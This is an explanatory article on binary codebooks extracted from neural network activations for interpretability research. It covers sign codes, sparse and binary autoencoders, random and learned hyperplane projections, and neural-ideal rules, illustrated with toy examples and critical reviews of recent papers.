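# Extracting binary codebooks from neural network activations

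## What is a binary codebook of a network's activations?

An artificial neural network processes an input by computing long lists of real numbers, called its activations. To build a binary codebook, a researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, replaces each list with a string of zeros and ones, and collects the strings that occur, or the patterns behind them. This is one way to start making sense of the activations. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. It falls within the branch that examines a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call mechanistic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

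"Binary codebook extraction" describes several methods and is not the name of a single algorithm. Some researchers read one bit directly from each neuron. Others train a small second network to produce the bits, or make the original network choose from a learned list of vectors. The vocabulary comes partly from mathematical neuroscience, where a codeword is a pattern of firing and silent cells, and partly from signal processing, where engineers compress data by replacing each vector with an entry from a short list.

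### Layers, activations and hidden states

A network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common choice, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. The activations of one layer form a vector, also known as a hidden state.

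Bits might suit such a vector for a geometric reason. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the points where a neuron's weighted sum equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Every input falls on one side or the other. A layer of 500 neurons has 500 of these boundaries, and 500 bits are enough to record which side of each one an input is on.

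In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector, called a hidden state, at every layer. Attention modules move information between tokens, while MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. Researchers can therefore collect activations inside an MLP, at its output, or from the residual stream.

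### A toy example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the network reads four words. The numbers below are invented. Encoding an activation vector means assigning it a string of bits, called its codeword. The simplest encoder uses binarisation, which compares each activation with a threshold (here 1.0 for all three neurons) and writes 1 if the activation is larger and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Codeword |
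|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 110 |
| cow | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 110 |
| tractor | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 011 |
| tram | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 001 |

In this table, the first bit seems to stand for animals, the second for farms and the third for machines. Real neurons are seldom this easy to interpret. These apparent meanings also depend on the threshold. At zero instead of 1.0, horse would keep the codeword 110 and the other three words would all get 111.

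The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ. Horse and cow are at distance 0, tractor and tram at distance 1, tractor and either animal at distance 2, and tram and either animal at distance 3. Göring and colleagues divide this count by the number of neurons, which makes distances comparable between layers of different widths.

Decoding goes the other way, from a codeword to an approximate activation vector. Give each bit a vector of its own, and add up the vectors whose bits are 1, together with a fixed bias vector b:

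x̂ = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the bits and x̂ is the reconstruction. For the toy layer, let b = (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), each neuron's average activation over the inputs for which its bit is 0. Let v₁ = (1.9, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1.6, 0) and v₃ = (0, 0, 1.9). The nonzero entry of each vᵢ is neuron i's average activation when its bit is 1 minus its average when its bit is 0. The codeword 110 then decodes to b + v₁ + v₂ = (2.0, 2.0, 0.1). Tractor decodes to (0.1, 2.0, 2.0) and tram to (0.1, 0.4, 2.0).

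The reconstruction error is the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. For cow it is (−0.2, 0.6, 0.1), and the squares of its entries add up to 0.41. In this example, each codebook vector is nonzero for only one neuron, and there are as many bits as neurons. In a learned code, a codebook vector may be nonzero for every neuron in the layer, and there may be several times as many bits as neurons.

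### Two things called a codebook

In one usage, the codebook is the set of codewords that occur. Three bits allow eight codewords, and the toy layer produces three of them, so its codebook is {110, 011, 001}. Mathematicians call such a set a neural code. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) defines it as any set of binary strings of a given length, as does *Neural codes via homological invariants of polarized neural ideals* (2026).

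Yerrapati and colleagues also compute a separate set of codewords for each class that a network distinguishes. Their smallest example is a network for exclusive-or, whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The code covers two input neurons and two hidden neurons. Inputs with answer 1 give the codewords 1010 and 0110, and those with answer 0 give 0000 and 1111. The two sets do not overlap, so the codeword alone determines the answer. Communications engineers also use the term in this sense. *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training* (2025) uses "binary codebook" for the set of codewords that a trained network uses to send messages, and analyzes the Hamming distances between them.

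In the other usage, the codebook is the list of vectors that a code selects from, which for the toy layer is v₁, v₂ and v₃. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replace a hidden state with the sum of the few vectors from a learned list that are closest to it in direction, which is a form of vector quantisation. They call the list the codebook and each vector a code. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of this method, *codebook features*, describes the codebook as specifying all the states that a layer can be in.

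The list of vectors and the set of codewords can differ greatly in size, though the two are easy to confuse. If a code may select any subset of 20 vectors, more than a million combinations are possible, and the number that occur has to be counted. *Interpretable Sparse Binary Coding*, or *ISBC* (2026), describes bits learned for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. One fit on a collection of news articles, with a target of about six active bits per text, produced 12,174 distinct codewords.

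### Why an interpreter might want bits

A bit marks a feature as either present or absent, and a person can look up every input on which it was present. For example, Tamkin and colleagues describe a code that activates mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", so one might guess that it has to do with fire. With a continuous value, the person also has to decide how large a value counts as present, and the weak activations, which nobody looks at, may carry information of their own.

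Bits are also easy to count and compare. A computer can tally how often each codeword occurs, find pairs of bits that are never on together, and measure Hamming distances between millions of inputs, using operations that take very little compute.

Entropy, a measure of how much information something carries, becomes simple too. If a bit equals 1 for a fraction p of the inputs, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

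The result is 1 bit when p is one half, and 0 when the bit never changes. In the toy layer, the first and third bits are on for half of the inputs and have entropy 1. The second is on for three quarters and has entropy 0.81. This formula doesn't apply to a vector of real numbers. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that calculating the entropy of such a vector requires estimating a probability density and integrating over it numerically, and that the computation needed for the integral grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

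Adding up the entropies of the individual bits gives the entropy of the codewords only if the bits are independent. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit. Here the three entropies add up to 2.81 bits, but the codewords carry only 1.5 bits, since 110 occurs half of the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The sum is too high because the bits depend on one another. For example, neuron 3 is on exactly when neuron 1 is off, so its bit adds no information once neuron 1's bit is known.

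Binary codes also take less storage. Three activations stored as 16-bit numbers take 48 bits, and their codeword takes 3. The saving depends on the original number format. The thesis *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* reports 60-fold compression with no loss in the quality of the interpretations.

### What the bits leave out

Binarisation discards magnitude. Cow activates neuron 2 almost twice as strongly as horse does, but the two words have the same codeword and the same reconstruction. If the decoder could multiply v₁ and v₂ by any positive number instead of by 1, it could rebuild cow as (1.8, 2.6, 0.1) and cut the squared error from 0.41 to 0.01.

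Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that forcing every feature to be 0 or 1 increased the reconstruction error in language models. Whether losing the magnitudes matters depends on how the network uses them. If a neuron's output rises steadily with the severity of a complaint, a single bit can only separate mild complaints from severe ones. If the network only uses whether the neuron is on or off, the bit keeps nearly all the information.

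### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Thresholding single neurons works in the toy example because each neuron stands for one concept, but such neurons are rare in language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron that activated for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions by letting features share neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and the hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small ReLU networks that learn to do this on artificial data, including one that represents five features in two dimensions.

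The additive part of the idea has some support in vision models. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, found that adding the hidden vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gave a vector close to the one for a picture of both. The effect was statistically significant over ten further examples, but did not appear when they added the raw pixels. Superposition as a whole remains unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

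If the hypothesis holds, thresholding individual neurons will give misleading codes. Suppose the toy network also marks red things by adding 0.7 to all three neurons. A red tram then has the activations (0.8, 1.1, 3.2) and the codeword 011, the same codeword as the tractor. The "farm" bit is on only because the tram is red. To get a useful code, one has to find the directions first.

The standard tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector x of length d into a code z of length m, where m is usually much larger than d. Its decoder then rebuilds x:

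z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices and e and b are bias vectors, all of them learned. Each column of D is a vector in the activation space, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that vector to add. An entry together with its vector is a feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

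The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength, which makes the code z sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Penalizing the number of active features would be preferable, but that number stays constant under almost every small change to the weights, so it gives no useful gradient for training. With a penalty on strength, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the entries of z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, without making the reconstruction worse, so the columns usually have to keep length one. A variant named TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero.

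A transcoder has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a network component, typically an MLP block, from that component's input. Its features therefore describe what the component does to a vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features describe the vector itself.

In both models the code consists of real numbers. If the entries of z can only be 0 or 1, the decoder equation becomes the one from the toy example, with more bits and with vectors learned in training.

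### Extraction and binarised networks

A separate line of research also turns activations or weights into bits, but for speed. Cho and colleagues trace binary neural networks to 2016 work by Hubara and others, from which they borrow a way to train through the rounding step. *BTC-LLM* (2025), part of this line, also uses the term "binary codebook", for a list of short vectors of −1s and +1s. The method cuts a language model's weights into blocks and stores only the number of a list entry for each block, so that table lookups can replace multiplications. It succeeds if the model stays accurate and runs efficiently, even if nobody knows what the entries mean.

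Researchers usually extract a codebook without changing the network, then try to work out what the bits stand for. Tamkin and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They build codebooks into a trained network and then train it further, so the network they interpret is a modified version of the original.

The table sets out the four families of extraction method.

| Family | What is fitted | What a bit means | Example |
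|---|---|---|---|
| Sign codes | Nothing; the threshold is zero | The neuron's output is positive | Göring and colleagues |
| Counting and factorisation | Sets of codewords, or groups of bits that recur, in an existing table of codes | In the table, a neuron is above its threshold; after factorisation, a recurring group is present | Yerrapati and colleagues (counting) |
| Binary autoencoders and transcoders | An encoder and a decoder | A learned feature is present, and its vector enters the reconstruction | Cho and colleagues; Quirke and colleagues |
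| Vector quantisation | A list of vectors, sometimes along with the network's own weights | A vector in the list is among those selected | Tamkin and colleagues |

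## Can a code be read from the signs of a network's neurons?

Sign codes are the easiest of the four families to compute because they require no fitting. In a ReLU network, the bits also determine exactly which linear formula the network applies to its input.

### Regions of a ReLU network

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons, each neuron's hyperplane is a line in the input plane. The neuron is on (its output is positive) on one side of the line and off on the other. Three lines can cut the plane into at most seven regions, and all inputs in a region produce the same three-bit codeword, so at least one of the eight possible codewords never occurs. With 500 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 125,251 regions, so at most that many of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible codewords can occur.

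Inside a region the network is affine, which means that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. To see why, put the on/off bits of the hidden layer on the diagonal of a matrix G, with zeros everywhere else. ReLU multiplies each weighted sum by its bit, so the output is

f(x) = VG(Wx + b) + c = (VGW)x + (VGb + c)

Here W and b are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, and V and c are those of the output layer. As long as no neuron switches, G and the matrix VGW stay the same. Each further ReLU layer adds another diagonal matrix, and the same substitution works. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer is flat in the space of the preceding layer, but in the input space it can bend where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron.

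The regions are convex polyhedra. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Jamil, King and colleagues, 2022) treats each polyhedron as a point in a graph and connects two points when their polyhedra share a face. Neighbours differ in exactly one bit, so a path between two regions is at least as long as their Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. The graph is much too large to search, so the paper uses the Hamming distance in place of the path length.

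Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights will usually have different regions. Their codewords can't be compared bit by bit.

### Hash codes and bit vectors

Researchers were using these patterns as codes some years before the current interest in them. According to Göring and colleagues, He et al. found in 2021 that the pattern in a trained classifier can work as a hash code, a compact label for looking things up. That year, Park et al. designed a way to train an encoder without class labels so that its binary activation codes would be more useful for classification and retrieval. Later researchers extracted partial patterns typical of a class and used them to verify a network's answers.

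Jamil and colleagues studied ResNet-50, an image classifier with 17 ReLU layers. One image gives about 6.3 million bits, which they call its bit vector. They compared the bit vectors of 50,000 ordinary photographs with those of adversarial versions, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier fail. Many bits were useless for this comparison. In the third ReLU layer, for example, more than 15% of the neurons were on for every ordinary photograph.

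No single bit separated the two groups perfectly, but a few came fairly close. In the tenth ReLU layer, three neurons were off for more than 77% of the ordinary images and on for more than 77% of the adversarial ones. Jamil and colleagues combined the votes of such bits and identified adversarial images with around 90% accuracy. They left the comparison with existing detectors to later work, so the result shows that the bits contain relevant information but not that they are the best source of it.

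*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. The method first groups the training examples of each class by the Hamming distance between their activation patterns, then records the range of activation values in each group. A new input is suspicious if its activations fall outside many of these ranges. The bits are used only for grouping, and the detector still needs the magnitudes. For convolutional networks, the method replaces the bits with the fraction of image positions at which a channel is on.

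Jamil's later thesis, *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, argues for using bits to interpret networks. Magnitudes mix up whether a neuron takes part with how strongly it does, and they change when a layer is rescaled. The thesis introduces Quant-CAM, which uses the bits to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that matter for the classification. Two standard tests of such maps are deletion, which removes the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence drops, and insertion, which adds the pixels back in the same order. On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM beat an established method, Score-CAM, by 8% on deletion and 2% on insertion, and took minutes rather than hours. These figures come from the abstract. The full text is under embargo until January 2028, so outsiders can't yet check how the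 method builds its maps.

### The sign code

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU in place of ReLU. These functions shrink negative sums without setting them to zero, so the network is no longer affine within a region. Göring and colleagues set out to test whether the on/off pattern still matters in such networks. They consider activation functions whose output always has the same sign as the input, including ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh. A neuron's output h then splits exactly into two factors:

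h = S × M

S is the sign of h, +1 or −1, and M is its magnitude. If a neuron outputs −0.3, then S is −1 and M is 0.3. Zero counts as negative, so for ReLU the sign shows whether the neuron is on or off. A network's sign code is the list of S values for all its hidden neurons.

The paper claims that networks with the same weights have the same sign code whichever of these activation functions they use. This is only guaranteed in the first hidden layer. Later layers receive the activation function's outputs, which differ between SiLU and tanh, so the weighted sums in those layers can differ in sign.

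In a plain feedforward network, extraction takes one comparison per neuron. Convolutional layers need more care because they apply each filter at every position of the image, so a layer with 256 filters and an 8 by 8 grid of positions has 16,384 signs. Göring and colleagues divide each filter's grid into four quarters and keep the majority sign in each, which leaves 1,024 bits. This discards much of the information about where in the image a filter responded.

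In residual networks and transformers, blocks add the result of a computation to their input, so there is a choice of which vectors to use. The sign of the sum can differ from the sign of the input. The paper records signs both inside the blocks and after the addition.

| Architecture | Where the signs come from | Signs used in the nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | Output of every hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
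| Residual network (ResNet-18) | First activation layer; inside each block; output of each block | Output of the last block |
| Vision transformer | Residual stream after attention; hidden neurons of each MLP; output of each block | Output of the last block |

### Classifying images by Hamming distance

Göring and colleagues tested how much the signs reveal about an image's class by building a classifier that uses only the signs from the last hidden layer or block, without the magnitudes or the network's weights. For each test image, it finds the 15 training images with the closest codewords and picks their most common class.

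The paper tests the method on 540 models, covering three architectures, four activation functions, three collections of small images, five training-set sizes and three random seeds. The method's accuracy was close to the network's in every case. The paper calls the difference between their error rates the sign gap. In separate tests with the SiLU activation function on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gap was large for narrow or shallow networks and fell below 0.03 once they were both wide and deep.

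The trend is less smooth than the paper suggests. In a check on three feedforward networks trained on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the network with 8 layers of 256 neurons was 81.7% accurate, and the signs of its neurons gave at most 80.9%. The network with 8 layers of 1,024 neurons was 82.6% accurate, but its signs gave at most 78.0%. The gap was larger in this wider network, but it closed again when the network had two more layers.

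For feedforward networks on SVHN, the paper rules out one trivial explanation, neural collapse. In this state, which occurs late in training, all inputs of a class have nearly the same activations, so almost any code would work. For most widths and depths, activations varied more within classes than between them, and assigning each image to the nearest class average gave at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the full networks.

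Still, predicting the class is an easy test for a code, because distinguishing ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits and a wide layer provides a thousand. Equal error rates also don't mean that the two classifiers make the same mistakes. The paper doesn't apply the same nearest-neighbour method to the real-valued activations, a useful control that would show how much discarding the magnitudes affects the error rate.

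### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

A code can contain the class even if the network doesn't use it. Göring and colleagues therefore ran two interventions on trained networks. In one, they reversed the signs of randomly chosen neurons in every hidden layer and passed the altered activations through the rest of the network. In the other, they saved all the signs from a run of the unaltered network, then replaced the magnitudes of the chosen neurons with absolute values of draws from a normal distribution while restoring the saved signs at every layer.

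Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, in both feedforward and residual networks and with all four activation functions. Replacing every magnitude reduced accuracy less. The residual networks still reached 93–95%, while the feedforward networks lost about 2 percentage points with tanh, 32 with SiLU, 34 with GELU and 36 with ReLU.

The larger losses plausibly occur because the random draws make neurons that are off as large as neurons that are on. With ReLU and its smooth relatives, neurons that are off normally have small or zero magnitudes. Tanh treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, so a neuron's magnitude is similar for both signs.

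From all this the paper concludes that signs are causally dominant, but the two interventions differ in more than what they destroy.

Restoring the signs matters most. When all magnitudes are random, the last hidden layer consists of the saved signs multiplied by fresh random numbers, and the random numbers in earlier layers have no effect on it. Replacing every magnitude in the network is therefore equivalent to replacing only those in the last hidden layer, and the experiment tests whether the output layer can classify from signs. The network computed the saved signs with all its magnitudes intact, so the result doesn't show that earlier layers can work without magnitudes. Flipped signs are not restored, so the damage in one layer changes the next, which then receives random flips of its own.

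The perturbations also differ in size. Reversing the sign of an activation h changes it by 2h, and the square of that is 4h². If each neuron flips with probability a, the expected squared change to the whole vector is therefore

4a‖h‖²

Flipping 20% of the signs in a layer produces an expected squared change of 0.8 times the squared length of the vector. If the layer's magnitudes follow the same distribution as the random numbers that replace them, replacing every magnitude moves the vector about as far, with an expected squared change of about 0.73 times the squared length. Per neuron, a flip therefore produces more than five times the squared change of a replacement. The signs look special in a comparison by share of neurons partly because a flip is a bigger change.

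Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the design is asymmetric and defend it as a way to isolate the magnitudes. They hold the signs fixed because corrupted magnitudes would otherwise flip signs in later layers, and they want to know how much of the computation remains. In residual networks, a great deal does. The question is reasonable, but the result doesn't show whether the network tolerates errors in magnitudes better than errors in signs. To test that, one could match the two perturbations by squared distance and let both spread freely, or apply each in one layer and restore the signs in the layers after it.

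A summary table in the paper also lists vision transformers among the architectures for which the signs proved causal, but the paper reports interventions only on feedforward and residual networks.

### Pushing the codes of a class apart

In the paper's third experiment, on generalisation, Göring and colleagues measured how often an image's five nearest neighbours in Hamming distance belong to its class. Networks in which this share was high tended to do well on images that weren't in the training set, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across feedforward networks of different sizes.

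To test whether the relation is causal, they added a penalty to the training objective. For each image they computed a smooth approximation to the on/off bits of all hidden layers and scaled this vector to length one. The penalty is the squared inner product of two images' vectors, averaged over all pairs from the same class. It is small when images from the same class switch on different neurons. A SiLU network with 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, trained this way on SVHN, still classified at least 97% of its training images correctly, but its test accuracy dropped to about 40%.

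This shows that a network can memorise its training set without giving similar images similar codes, and that it then generalises badly. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the signs, because the penalty also destroys the similarity of the real-valued activations. If two images activate entirely different ReLU neurons, the inner product of their activation vectors is zero. As acknowledged in the paper, the penalty may affect correlated properties. When the team penalised matching signs instead of shared active neurons, SiLU, GELU and ReLU networks either trained unstably or kept some of their ability to generalise.

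### A classifier that uses only signs

The theoretical part of the paper asks when the magnitudes can change the network's answer. For each class c, the output layer computes a score (a logit) from the last hidden layer, and the class with the highest score wins:

f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c

Now replace each magnitude Mⱼ with μⱼ(Sⱼ), neuron j's average magnitude over all inputs for which it has that sign. No other guess based on the neuron's own sign has a smaller mean squared error. The score then splits into a part that depends only on the sign code and a remainder:

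f_c = [Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))

The part in square brackets is what the output layer would compute if a decoder replaced each bit of the codeword with the neuron's average activation for that bit. The toy decoder for horse, cow, tractor and tram worked the same way, but with a threshold of 1.0 instead of zero.

The classifier based on the bracketed part can only disagree with the network if, for some rival class, the remainder is at least as large as the lead that the signs give to the network's choice over that rival. Göring and colleagues define a score Z for each input. It is the size of that lead divided by the typical size of the remainder among inputs with the same codeword and the same predicted class, taken for the rival where this ratio is smallest. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives a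 probability of at most 1/Z² that a given rival causes a disagreement. Adding up the C − 1 rivals gives

share of disagreements ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z²

With ten classes, if Z is 3 for every input, the right-hand side equals 1, which is uninformative. If Z is 10 for every input, it equals 9%. For SiLU networks on CIFAR-10, the median Z ranged from about 4 to about 10 in the configurations the paper lists. In deep, wide networks, the measured disagreement was below 10%.

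The theory also suggests that Z should increase with the square root of the layer's width, because the neurons' contributions to the lead add up while their deviations partly cancel. The reported values rise more slowly. In networks with six hidden layers, going from 64 to 4,096 neurons per layer raised Z from about 4 to about 9, whereas square-root growth would have raised it to about 32. The prediction assumes that each neuron's average contribution stays the same relative to the noise, which evidently isn't true here.

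The median Z was only about 0.5 for tanh, and residual networks can also have low values. The bound therefore gives little information about the networks that tolerated random magnitudes best, so the argument for them depends on the interventions.

All the evidence comes from classifiers trained on small images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR. Göring and colleagues leave large networks, language models and tasks other than classification to future work. They also don't claim that the individual bits are interpretable, and a polysemantic neuron is still polysemantic when reduced to its sign.

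### Why signs suit the residual stream less well

A neuron's sign has meaning because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and zero is a special point for that function. The same reasoning applies inside a transformer's MLP, but not to the residual stream, because no activation function acts on it.

Suppose we apply the same rotation Q to every vector h in the residual stream. Each module first multiplies the vector it reads by a weight matrix A. If we replace A with AQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the module computes the same thing as before, since AQᵀQh = Ah. The matrices that write to the stream need a matching change. Modules usually read the stream through a normalisation step that divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. If the step also scales each coordinate separately, those scale factors can be moved into A before the rotation.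 The rotated network then gives the same outputs as the original for every input.

A rotation can change the signs of a network's activations without changing its behaviour. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have the codeword 11. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12), with codewords 11 and 01, so their Hamming distance rises from 0 to 1. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a coordinate's sign to mean anything, although training may still favour certain axes because common optimisers adjust each coordinate separately.

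This seems to conflict with the results for vision transformers, where the signs of the last block's output, taken from the residual stream, did about as well as the network. The two are consistent if the axes work like arbitrary cuts through the space, because enough such cuts will distinguish similar vectors from dissimilar ones even if no single cut is meaningful.

### Random hyperplanes

Projecting the vector before thresholding it lets us choose the cuts. The simplest version uses random vectors r₁, r₂ and so on, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution. Bit i of the code for x is 1 if rᵢ · x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each rᵢ defines a hyperplane through the origin, and bit i records which side x is on.

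For two vectors at an angle t, measured in radians, the probability that a given bit differs is

t/π

This is because the random hyperplane cuts the plane containing both vectors in a line through the origin, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The line separates the vectors only if it passes through the angle t between them, which covers a share t/π of all directions. For vectors at 60 degrees, the probability is one third. With 900 random bits, about 300 will differ, give or take 14, which gives the angle to within about 3 degrees.

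The formula depends only on the angle, so rotating the residual stream makes no difference on average. The number of bits can also be chosen freely. Göring and colleagues use a variant with random entries of +1 and −1 to shorten sign codes of ten thousand bits or more to 2,048. However, a random bit has no meaning of its own. The code preserves which inputs are similar but does not show why, and it ignores the length of the vectors.

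### Learned projections

One can also train the projection for a task instead of drawing it at random. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained projection to give a language model a lookup table for common short patterns, such as the words of a familiar name. It normalises the hidden state, multiplies it by a learned matrix and thresholds each entry of the result at zero. It then packs the bits into groups of four, called routes, so that each route holds one of 16 symbols. A hidden state with 1,024 entries becomes 256 symbols. Within each route, the symbols of the last two or three tokens form an address in a table of learned vectors. The method weights the retrieved vectors by how well they fit the current context and adds the result to the hidden state.

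Training the matrix is difficult because a small change to it usually leaves every bit unchanged. Training with the standard remedy, a made-up slope for the threshold, failed to converge in the paper's experiments. For each bit, the method instead looks up two table entries, one with the bit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and uses the difference to estimate how the bit affects the model's error. Bits whose projected value is close to zero receive the strongest adjustments.

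Zheng and colleagues modified Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to test how much information the binary symbols retain. They restricted its attention to a window of 2,048 tokens, so it could not directly use text from before that window, and added a retrieval module that has to find relevant earlier positions by their binary symbols alone.

| Task | Full attention | Window only | Window and binary retrieval |
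|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six long-text tasks | 59.21 | 29.41 | 57.14 |
| Finding a planted item in a 32,000-token text | 100.00 | 6.20 | 100.00 |
| Summarising government reports | 31.11 | 13.08 | 26.19 |

The module recovered 93% of the performance lost because of the window. On general language tests, the modified model averaged 0.705, compared with 0.710 for full attention.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the binary states keep the critical information. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the bits work as keys, which must lead to the right stored content but don't have to contain it. The modified model also went through further training on long texts and instructions. The full-attention model probably didn't, since its scores on five general tests are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the untouched base model. Some of the recovery may be due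 to this difference in training.

Adding the module to read a network can also change how the network performs. In another experiment, the team added a lookup table to Qwen3-1.7B, froze the original weights and trained only the new part on text about driving. The model's average score on general tests fell from 0.726 to 0.670.

In *Lngram v2*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what the symbols mean. They trained a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters with 128 routes in each of two layers, then recorded the symbols for 10,000 photographs. For each of 3,000 held-out images, they found the ten most similar of the 7,000 others and used these neighbours to predict which objects the image contained and what its caption mentioned. They measured similarity by counting the routes on which two images' symbols differed, with fewer differences meaning greater similarity.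 They repeated the procedure with the continuous hidden states and with a baseline that had only incidental information, such as the position in the image. They scored each method by average precision, which is higher when the method ranks the correct images first.

The symbols kept 82–84% of the hidden states' advantage over the baseline in layer 1 and 66–74% in layer 13. A code of 512 random hyperplanes would also preserve many of the nearest neighbours, and comparing the symbols with such a code would show how much of this result is due to training.

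Single symbols also have meanings, though mostly weak ones. In layer 1, symbol 10 on route 75 raises the probability of a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%. In layer 13, symbol 14 on route 53 raises the probability of a person from 53.6% to 63.3%. About 14,000 such associations could be tested on held-out images, and 66% of them held up. But most of what these codes express is in combinations of symbols. Predictions that combined all 128 routes were 2 to 12 times as good as those from the best single route, even when that route was chosen separately for each image and concept.

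## How are recurring patterns found in a table of binary codes?

Much of the information in a binary code is in combinations of bits. To look for recurring combinations, one can arrange the codes in a table with one row per input and one column per bit. For the toy layer, a list of the distinct rows was a little shorter than the table. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the list may be no shorter, because almost every input can have its own codeword. A small codebook must then use units coarser than whole codewords, such as the bits that members of a class share, or groups of bits that switch on together.

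### Rules that the codewords of a class obey

Yerrapati and colleagues sort the table by class. The codewords that a class's training examples produce form its allowed code space, and all others count as forbidden. They then turn the list into equations using neural ideals, which Curto and others introduced in 2013 to study biological neurons.

The equations use arithmetic on bits, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each codeword has a polynomial that equals 1 on that codeword and 0 on all others. For the codeword 100, it is x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃). The neural ideal contains the polynomials of all forbidden codewords, plus everything built by adding them or multiplying them by other polynomials. Every polynomial in the ideal is zero on all allowed codewords, and at least one is nonzero on each forbidden codeword. A few polynomials, called generators, are often enough to produce all the others.

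The toy layer allows 110, 011 and 001 and forbids the other five codewords. Two generators describe this:

1 − x₁ − x₃ and x₁(1 − x₂)

The first expression is zero when exactly one of neurons 1 and 3 is on. The second is zero unless neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Only the three allowed codewords make both expressions zero. The algebra turns a list of codewords into readable rules, one of which amounts to "every animal here is a farm animal".

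For the exclusive-or network, the fourteen forbidden codewords of class 1 reduce to similar rules: hidden neuron x₃ is on, hidden neuron x₄ is off, and exactly one of the inputs x₁ and x₂ is on. Neuron x₃ is on if at least one input is 1, and x₄ is on only if both are. The rule about the inputs restates exclusive-or and appears because the code includes the inputs. Only the two rules about hidden neurons describe how the network works.

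The paper's main theorem is that an input belongs to a class exactly when all the generators for that class are zero on its codeword. The proof assumes that two classes never share a codeword. This holds if the code includes binary inputs, since the codeword then identifies the input. It can fail for a code of hidden neurons only, because the boundary between two classes can pass through a single region of a ReLU network.

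Another problem is that the allowed codewords come from a finite sample. The paper's larger example is a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Eighty neurons allow about 10²⁴ codewords, but MNIST has only roughly 6,000 training images per digit. Almost every codeword is therefore forbidden only because no training image produced it, and a new image of a 3 would break the rules for 3 if its codeword differed from all earlier ones by even a single bit. By a second theorem, the ideal stops changing once the sample is large enough, but the theorem doesn't give the required size, and any finite training set meets this condition once all of it has been used.

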